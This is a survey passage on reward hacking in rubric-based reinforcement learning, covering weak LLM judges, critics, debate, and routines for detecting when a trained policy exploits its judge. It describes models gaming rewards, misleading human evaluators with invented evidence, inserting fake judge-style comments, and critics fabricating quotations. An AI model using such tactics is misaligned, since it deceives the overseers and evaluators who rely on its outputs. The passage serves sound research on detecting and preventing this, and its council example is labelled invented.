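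Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time, so there was no consistent weakness that training could exploit. They also replaced the tests with models that read the code. The best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each result comes from a single run.

### The same training with a weak and a strong judge

The most detailed study of rubric training is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). It trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but was not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak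 judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. The strong judge agreed with it on 92% in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had rejected at the previous checkpoint and now accepted. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that the whole panel considers undeserved:

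exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly accepted criteria

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two thirds of the new credit was for criteria the panel judged unmet. This share can rise just because real improvements run out, so it needs to be read alongside the scores. The medical policy did improve at first, with the panel's score rising from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps. The panel's score then stopped improving, while the weak judge's score kept climbing.

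The policy trained with the weak judge had a similar turning point on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain, although the paper's text gives the loss as a quarter. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

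Using a larger policy did not prevent exploitation. Medical runs that trained 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies with the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. However, the panel gave the larger policies higher scores overall.

The panel's verdicts can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with about 3,200 expert labels in each subject, averaging the F1 scores for passes and fails. Panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong judge matched the panel members on this measure, so some of its apparent false credit may be the panel's mistake. But the false-credit rate also misses any undeserved credit that even one panel member gave too. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so chance could have affected the exact figures.

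### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to sort the 53,447 cases of false credit from the four main runs by the kind of error the judge made. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the judge did | Share of cases | Criterion | What the council's report contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Gives the saving per home and its margin of error" | Only the saving |
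| Took implied content as stated | 34.6% | "States that the households volunteered" | A remark that the council advertised the pilot |
| Matched too loosely | 29.4% | "Warns that batteries recharging together could create a new peak" | A remark that charging affects the grid |

The first kind of error occurred even though the judge's prompt said to accept a compound criterion only if the answer met every part. This is the partial satisfaction error that Peng and colleagues found on RuVerBench. Training will tend to increase lenient errors like this one but not overly strict ones, because wrongly rejected answers earn less reward.

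The weak judge gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but the mix of the three kinds of false credit was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors are basic limitations of judging with rubrics, not weaknesses of one model. That is plausible, but both judges come from OpenAI, and the categories are broad enough to cover quite different mistakes. The comparison still suggests that a stronger judge's criteria will need the same repairs, but less often.

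### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

Even with the strong judge, training produced a medical policy that did better under the rubrics but worse on general quality. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged general quality without them.

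They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics offer a likely explanation. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and absence criteria, such as "contains no incorrect statements", carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose by 14.9 points and the share of absence criteria met fell by 2.0. The effect on the total score was therefore about

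0.902 · 14.9 − 0.086 · 2.0 ≈ 13.4 − 0.2 = 13.2 points

The policy could make more errors with almost no penalty. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and its largest gain was on criteria that require safety disclaimers, where the share met rose from 26% to 60%.

Longer answers contain more claims, so they have more chances to be wrong. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not a higher share of incorrect claims (−0.01). So the policy may have become less accurate mainly by saying more. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy with different weights to see whether the loss of accuracy would disappear.

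The judges without rubrics were not entirely neutral either, because their instructions favored conciseness and defined factual correctness by the number of false claims. A long answer would therefore score lower than a short one with the same error rate. Still, it is hard to call a medical answer better when it is nearly three times as long and contains more false statements, though a reader who wants every possible point covered might prefer the trained policy.

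By one panel member's ratings, a stronger training judge reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model when the judge had no rubric.

### People can be misled too

Earlier work found a similar effect when people gave the verdicts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. The rewards for question answering came from models that imitated human judgments. A program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

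New evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

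After training, the evaluators' overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but the correctness of the outputs barely improved. The comparison used only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the result. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes, so reduced effort doesn't explain it either.

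After training, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' errors contain fewer visible slips, and training had a similar effect here without making the models much better at the task. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less, so the imperfect reward seems to be the main cause.

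The models are now very old, and evaluators with more time or expertise might do better. Still, a team can't rely on someone who reads a few outputs to notice reward hacking, because that person may be misled in the same way as the judge.

### Noticing when training has stopped helping

The training reward is no help in deciding when to stop, since it usually keeps rising. A stronger panel can reveal the turning point, but it is expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that uses only the policy. At each checkpoint:

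1. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. They measure how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it.
3. They subtract one from the other:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

The gap is normally negative because the answers are more likely when the rubric is in the prompt. A gap of −0.3 means a token is typically 74% as likely without the rubric as with it (e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.74). The gap closes as the policy learns to write the kind of answer without the rubric that it would write with it.

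In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With a weak judge, the training reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint, long after the panel's score had peaked. But the gap probably can't detect an incomplete rubric, because it compares the policy with answers written to satisfy that rubric.

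A record of the training can also reveal exploitation. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave their judge a known bias, a bonus for an irrelevant feature of style or format, so that they could tell exactly when exploitation began. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. Exploitation started sooner when the feature was already about as common in good answers as in bad ones than when it was more typical of bad answers.

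Wang and colleagues then gave an AI agent the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but didn't tell it what the bias was. By comparing early outputs with late ones, the agent found the start of exploitation in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps for the best version. Two monitors that read each step separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained exploitation, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The experiments also mostly used one 4-billion-parameter policy and planted one bias at a time, whereas a real judge may have several.

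### Changing the rubric at every step

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make false credit less dependable by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. It ignores the same criteria for all answers to a prompt so that their rewards stay comparable. A shallow answer that exploits one criterion then earns nothing from it at many steps, while an answer that is better on many criteria will usually still score well.

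In the medical run with no criteria dropped, GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the stronger judge. The score given by the training judge climbed to 72%, while the score given by the stronger judge peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined. Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and it raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. For the largest policy in science, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped and 21.5 points with none dropped.

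The published figures also show how little the training judge could distinguish by the end. At step 600 of the medical run without dropout, the two judges' verdicts on every 100 criteria were, on average:

| | Stronger judge accepts | Stronger judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge accepts | 46.2 | 41.5 |
| Training judge rejects | 2.5 | 9.8 |

If the stronger judge is right, the training judge's true positive rate was 46.2 / 48.7 = 95% and its true negative rate was only 9.8 / 51.3 = 19%, which gives a *J* of 0.14. With half the criteria dropped, the answers met 52.3% of the criteria instead of 48.7%, but *J* was still about 0.15. So dropout improved the policy's answers without making the judge much better at recognizing the remaining failures.

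Dropping similar criteria together helps more. If two criteria test the same thing and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, both disappear only 25% of the time. Treating them as one block raises that to 50%. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, this added another 0.8 to 2.8 points. Dropping 60% of criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Nearly all these comparisons rest on one run per setting, and one model's verdicts serve as the reference.

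### More accurate verdicts don't always train a better policy

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that the training judge with the most accurate verdicts can be the wrong choice when the differences in accuracy are small. They compared yes-or-no verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on each criterion. When GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, its ratings were less accurate than its yes-or-no verdicts in all four settings, but they trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Across both judges in the main experiments, ratings trained the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons.

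The likely reason is that ratings produce fewer ties. If all the answers to a prompt get the same total reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Suppose no draft of the council's report gives a proper margin of error, but one gives a rough range. A yes-or-no judge rejects them all, while a judge that gives ratings can give the rough range some credit.

Other choices also changed both the verdicts and the training:

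- *Giving the verdict before the explanation* trained the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. Compared with explaining first, it made the judges accept more good and more bad answers.
- *Judging all criteria in one request* also made the smaller judge more lenient, but it trained the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons. It usually produced more ties.

A judge's leniency alone therefore doesn't predict how well training will go. The differences were often small, such as 0.261 against 0.269 on HealthBench, and most of the policies had fewer than 2 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues also gave partial credit for ratings close to the reference, so the two formats' accuracies aren't strictly comparable.

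These results are consistent with the finding that a much weaker judge does serious damage. A useful training judge has to avoid giving false credit that the policy can learn to earn, and also notice differences between answers. Zhang and colleagues scored the trained policies with rubrics too, so their experiments couldn't show whether the answers had become longer, less relevant or less accurate in ways the rubrics didn't cover.

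## Making a criterion checkable and deciding who checks it

When a judge fails on a criterion, a team can often fix the check without switching to a better judge. The table lists five aids, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Aid | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the criterion as single observable conditions | Vague wording, credit for work that meets only part of a criterion | Missing evidence, arguments the judge can't follow |
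| Giving the judge a reference answer or source | Missing knowledge | Anything the reference doesn't cover |
| Giving the judge tools | Missing access, slips in calculation | Not knowing what to run or look up |
| Requiring evidence from the policy | The work of searching for evidence | Evidence that the policy invented or chose selectively |
| Adding a critic | Flaws the judge overlooks | Flaws the critic also overlooks, false objections the judge believes |

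### Rewriting the criterion

The criterion "The report says how the volunteers might differ from other households" gives the judge of the council's report something definite to look for, which "The argument is valid" does not. Judges seem to agree more on specific criteria like this. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared Sonnet and Flash on ResearcherBench, the two disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis but only 14–15% of those about depth or listing items. But the narrower criterion also requires less, so a report can meet it and still argue badly.

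Splitting a rubric into separate criteria can make the scores less accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of using models to grade open-ended work, including essays and biology answers. A single prompt containing the whole rubric came closest to the experts' grades and reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline graders. Splitting the rubric did consistently worse than simpler methods.

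This seems to conflict with *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, where three narrow questions together worked slightly better than any one alone. But Dev and colleagues measured how far scores were from an expert's numerical grade. An expert who gives an essay 4 out of 6 may be grading on an overall impression, which the sum of narrow verdicts might not match. Splitting a criterion makes more sense when it contains separate requirements and the gold labels cover each one. Dev and colleagues also think a list of items may help smaller models, but advise testing it against the single rubric first.

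### References, examples and tools

*No Free Labels* found that a good reference can matter more than the judge's ability. Graded examples are a weaker form of reference. Giving Rao and Callison-Burch's judge five of them raised its accuracy on 819 verdicts about chemistry answers from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. RoBERTa, a much older and smaller model that other researchers had trained on graded answers, reached 86.8% accuracy.

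A team with thousands of labels may do better to train a small judge than to prompt a large one. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trained critics of machine-learning research ideas, using the results of running the ideas as labels. A 9-billion-parameter critic was right 66.7% of the time after training, compared with 49.9% without training and 54.3% for the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Tools help when the judge could settle a question by running something or looking it up. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe a short program that gave the wrong answer for an input of 0. A critic pointed this out, but the judge could not run code, so it could not confirm the error by running the program on 0. Instead, it wrote a table of checks that included a special case for 0, which the program did not contain, and accepted the program with 99%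 confidence.

There is less evidence on how much tools help judges in general. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looks for solutions that reach the right answer by a shortcut instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Its judges erred mostly by missing shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve, and it predicts that judges will need tools and web access to catch these shortcuts. Tools alone won't be enough, because every step of a shortcut can be correct. For example, a calculator would confirm every line of a solution that finds a number by repeatedly halving the range it lies in, even though that solution skips the intended analysis.

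### Evidence from the policy

The rubric can require the policy to quote, beside each citation, the passage it relied on for the claim. A program can then confirm that the quotation appears in the source, leaving the judge to compare the claim with a short quotation. The judge also needs the surrounding text, because the policy could quote a sentence and leave out the next one, which says the opposite. The rubric can likewise require the calculation behind each figure.

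A policy's explanation of why it is right is much less useful. In Elasky and colleagues' logic puzzles, when the model that gave an answer could argue for it, the judges rejected fewer correct answers but accepted more wrong ones. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, wrong rejections fell from 21.0% to 2.5% of all answers, and wrong acceptances rose from 16.0% to 27.7%. Total errors fell, but if the verdicts serve as a training reward, the extra wrong acceptances may do more harm than the drop in wrong rejections does good. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on earlier experiments, describes a model judge that accepted a lone advocate's argument about 90% of the time.

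Training can also make a policy's outputs easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained models to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. Elasky and colleagues point out that this method is meant to make reasoning readable, not to make conclusions true.

Requiring a readable format can make a policy less accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) required a policy to write numbered steps of limited length while it trained on a weaker judge's verdicts. The policy's accuracy peaked lower than without the requirement and then fell quickly, perhaps because the formatting interfered with the mathematics. Requiring evidence that an outside check can contradict, such as a quotation or a test, is probably better than requiring a particular style of writing.

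### Adding a critic

A critic is a model that looks for flaws in the output before the judge decides. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues showed that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries. They also found that larger models' outputs are harder to criticize, but larger models are better critics. McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Critics can invent problems, so someone still has to check what they report.

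In a debate, two models argue in front of a judge. Early experiments found that this helped the judge when only the debaters could see a source text. The gains were smaller in Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' 2024 study, which included tasks where the weak judge could see the same material as the debaters.

Elasky and colleagues tried to find out when a critic helps in that harder situation. Their procedure was as follows:

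1. A stronger model, the author, answers a programming problem or a logic puzzle.
2. The same model, in the role of critic, says whether it agrees with the answer and why.
3. The author and critic exchange arguments.
4. A weaker judge reads everything and decides whether the answer is correct.

In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, only the author argues. The 976 programming problems had hidden tests, and each of the 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark had one correct grid, so the gold labels did not depend on anyone's opinion.

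The main measure was *macro-F1*. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", one calculates

F1 = 2 · hits / (2 · hits + misses + false alarms)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 75% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts all of them gets an F1 of 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". Its macro-F1 is only 0.43, although its accuracy is 75%.

The table shows how macro-F1 changed from consultancy to debate. The last two columns give the approximate share of wrong answers the judge accepted, calculated from the study's published error rates.

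| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 70% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt | 61% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 42% | 42% |
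| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 38% | 43% |

Debate helped a lot in three pairings and did not help in the other two. Where it helped, the judges still accepted between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers.

### When a critique helps

In the three successful pairings, the critic's own agree-or-disagree verdicts were better than those the judge gave from the answer alone, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. In all five, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone isn't enough for a pairing to succeed.

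One problem asked for a tree, a branching network of points, whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The program accepted totals that no such tree can have. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. When a critic pointed out that a tree with three points has a total of at least 5, the judge tried a smaller total, which neither the author nor the critic had done, and saw that the program built a tree with the wrong total.

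The judges that gained nothing tended to repeat the critic's claims without testing them. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking for 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but for only 16–31% with one. These figures come from Claude Opus reading the transcripts, and no person checked its readings.

A single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict after one critique as after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. On code, judging with the larger Qwen pairing cost about $0.016 per task with the answer alone, $0.021 with one critique and $0.059 with a full debate.

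A strong model can also be more useful as a critic than as the judge. Judging from the answer alone, Qwen3.5-35B had a macro-F1 of 0.66 and Qwen3.5-122B had 0.80. The smaller model reached 0.85 when it read one critique by the larger model. More text doesn't explain the gain, because adding a second author that argued for its own answer did not significantly help the smaller judge.

The two conditions are a promising hypothesis, but they rest on only five pairings. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones, so general ability may explain part of the result. Each critic and judge came from the same developer, and critics from other developers might catch different mistakes. Elasky and colleagues tested only tasks with definite answers and left rubrics and open-ended work to future research.

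Their critic was also free to agree with the author. In the comments on a follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, one reader said the setup sounded more like an elaborate grader than an adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. This matters little to a team that only wants better verdicts, but it matters more if the author and critic might both be willing to hide a flaw.

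*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used the adversarial version. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement about a little-known technology, and another defended a false one. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing only one side did not improve their accuracy.

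With critiques, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Before paying for critiques, a team should therefore use its labeled outputs to measure the critic's accuracy and the judge's accuracy with and without the critique. Adding judges is a less promising use of the money, since none of the panels in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* was significantly better than the best single judge.

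### Critics during training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested whether a critic can stop a policy from learning to exploit its judge. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell. The policy had learned to add comments written as if by the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its answers contained such comments.

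The judge stayed accurate for much longer when a critic trained alongside the policy and received a higher reward if the judge rejected an answer. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. The gain from adding a critic is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters when a team has no gold labels for deciding when to stop training.

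The critic can also learn to exploit the judge. Before the researchers limited the length of critiques, the critic won almost every case by writing long ones. When they used a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the author reply helped the weaker judge, though it had not helped in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where no model was trained on the verdicts. In a similar study by Wells and colleagues (2026), the author's accuracy improved but the critic still learned to win with false objections.

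### Critics on open-ended work

The closest evidence for research reports comes from peer review. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2 scored higher than each paper's best human reviewer on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported (60.0% against 48.2%). The AI reviewers raised more incorrect points than the best human reviewers, but their correct points were more often important and well supported.

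About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human had raised, so an AI critic might help find omissions and hidden assumptions. But two AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for two people, so a second AI critic will probably add less than a second person would.

These ratings show that models can write useful criticism of open-ended work, but not that a weaker judge reaches better verdicts after reading it. The AI review pilot at the AAAI-26 conference doesn't show that either, although *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several points, including technical accuracy. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial that will test this more directly. Fifty students will first review a paper alone, then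 either receive AI feedback or continue without it for the same length of time. The trial will measure whether the feedback helps them find major flaws without adding false ones.

It is sensible outside experiments too for judges to record a verdict before they see the critique. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to prove anything, but a shared critique could easily make reviewers less independent.

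The policy can also use a critique to revise its work before anyone judges it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that a weaker model's critiques improved a stronger model's answers on reasoning tasks, although bad critiques reduced the benefit. On open-ended science questions in *HeurekaBench* (2026), a final critique improved one model's poor answers but made its better ones worse. A team should keep the original answer to compare with the revision.

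### Who checks the council's report

We can now assign each of the ten criteria for the council's report to a program, the judge alone, the judge with an aid, or a sample of experts, or leave it unscored. The costs and the values of Youden's *J* (where 0 is no better than chance) are invented.

| Criterion | Who checks it | Preparation | *J*, judge alone | *J*, chosen checker | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
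| 1. At most 3,000 words | Program | None | 0.60 | 1.00 | Under $0.01 |
| 2. Required sections | Program | None | 0.90 | 1.00 | Under $0.01 |
| 3. States that the pilot covered 1,200 homes | Judge alone | None | 0.92 | 0.92 | $0.01 |
| 4. Correct figures | Judge with an aid | The correct values | 0.15 | 0.85 | $0.02 |
| 5. Citations support their claims | Judge with an aid | The sources, with a quotation for each citation | 0.10 | 0.60 | $0.40 |
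| 6. No false claims | No score | – | 0.02 | – | – |
| 7. Nothing important omitted | Judge with an aid | An expert's list of required points | 0.05 | 0.70 | $0.05 |
| 8. Code works | Program | Tests | 0.35 | 0.85 | $0.05 |
| 9. Valid argument | Expert sample | Agreed instructions for the experts | 0.05 | 0.80 | $150 for each report sampled |
| 10. Suitable tone | Judge with an aid | A description and rated examples | 0.30 | 0.55 | $0.02 |

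The automatic checks cost about $550 for 1,000 reports. Having an expert read the argument in every report would cost $150,000, while a sample of 40 would cost $6,000. The sample can show roughly how often the policy argues well, but not whether it does so in any particular one of the other 960 reports.

Some of these assignments change what the criterion means. Criterion 7 now measures only coverage of the expert's list, so the team should report the result as "covers the listed points". Criterion 6 gets no score because checking claims thoroughly takes a lot of work and still tends to miss something. The council can still send suspicious claims back to the author to correct. Criteria 4 and 5 already cover the factual errors that are easiest to check.

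Suppose the council is deciding whether to adopt a new policy. In its rubric, criteria 6 and 9 each carry 20% of the weight, and the other eight share the remaining 60%. The scores are again made up.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| The eight criteria with a working check | 80% | 76% |
| Valid argument, according to the judge | 88% | 96% |
| No false claims, according to the judge | 86% | 97% |
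| **Total with everything averaged in** | **82.8%** | **84.2%** |
| Valid argument, in expert samples of 40 reports | 55% | 50% |

The new policy appears better only because the judge accepts more reports on two criteria it can't check. On the eight criteria with a working check, the new policy is four points worse. The expert samples are too small to show whether its arguments are also worse.

Reporting three results for each policy is more accurate: the score on the eight criteria, the expert result with its margin of error, and "not verified" for false claims. If the council insists on one total, it can give a range. The old policy earns 0.6 · 80 + 0.2 · 55 = 59 points without the false-claims criterion, which could add 0 to 20 more. Its total is between 59% and 79%, and the new policy's is between 55.6% and 75.6%. The ranges overlap, so the council can't tell which policy is better overall.

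Rao and Callison-Burch's software has simpler ways to handle criteria that the judge can't assess, such as leaving them out of the total. Leaving them out gives the old policy 59 / 0.8 = 74% and the new one 55.6 / 0.8 = 70%. These scores are easy to read but don't show that a fifth of the rubric is missing. They are also risky as a training reward, because the policy could make more false claims without losing points. The results should still list the unscored criterion, and experts should check some reports for false claims before the council relies on a newly trained policy.

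### Keeping the checks working

A check that works today can fail when anything around it changes. A simple routine can catch most such failures:

1. *Plant errors.* Keep a set of outputs with known errors for each criterion, along with harmless edits for comparison.
2. *Retest after changes.* Run the set again whenever the judge, its prompt or its sources change. When the policy changes, plant new errors in the new policy's outputs.
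3. *Compare trends.* Record the judge's acceptance rate and regularly ask experts to label a fresh random sample of outputs.

The new errors matter because a fixed judge will give about the same verdicts on old files, however much the policy has changed. Critics also need retesting. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) warns that a fixed critic can stop suiting a policy as the policy improves.

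Some of the planted errors should be obvious, such as a report with its second half deleted. This error takes a few seconds to create, and a judge that misses it has a serious problem. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a judge whose verdicts were used to train a policy accepted 97% of the wrong answers that a length limit had cut off.

The main warning sign is a judge's acceptance rate that rises while the experts' approval rate doesn't. Suppose the judge accepts 85% of reports in March and 93% in June, while experts approve 26 of 40 in March and 25 of 40 in June. The judge may have become easier to satisfy, but it's also possible that the policy improved, because the difference between the two expert samples has a margin of error of about 21 points. Cutting the margin to 10 points would take about 175 reports in each sample.

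Planted errors can give a clearer answer for much less money. If the judge caught 42 of 50 in March and only 25 of 50 similar ones in June, its verdicts have almost certainly become less reliable. But this test covers only errors that someone thought to plant, so the team still needs the expert samples to find others.

Changes in the judge's explanations may also be a sign that a policy is exploiting it. As Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' policy learned to exploit its judge, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. However, assessments that stay long and detailed don't prove that the judge isn't being exploited.

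When a check fails its test, the team should stop using that criterion as a reward and remove it from the total until the check passes with an aid or a different checker. The team should also mark every score since the last successful test as doubtful, because the check may have started failing at any time after that.
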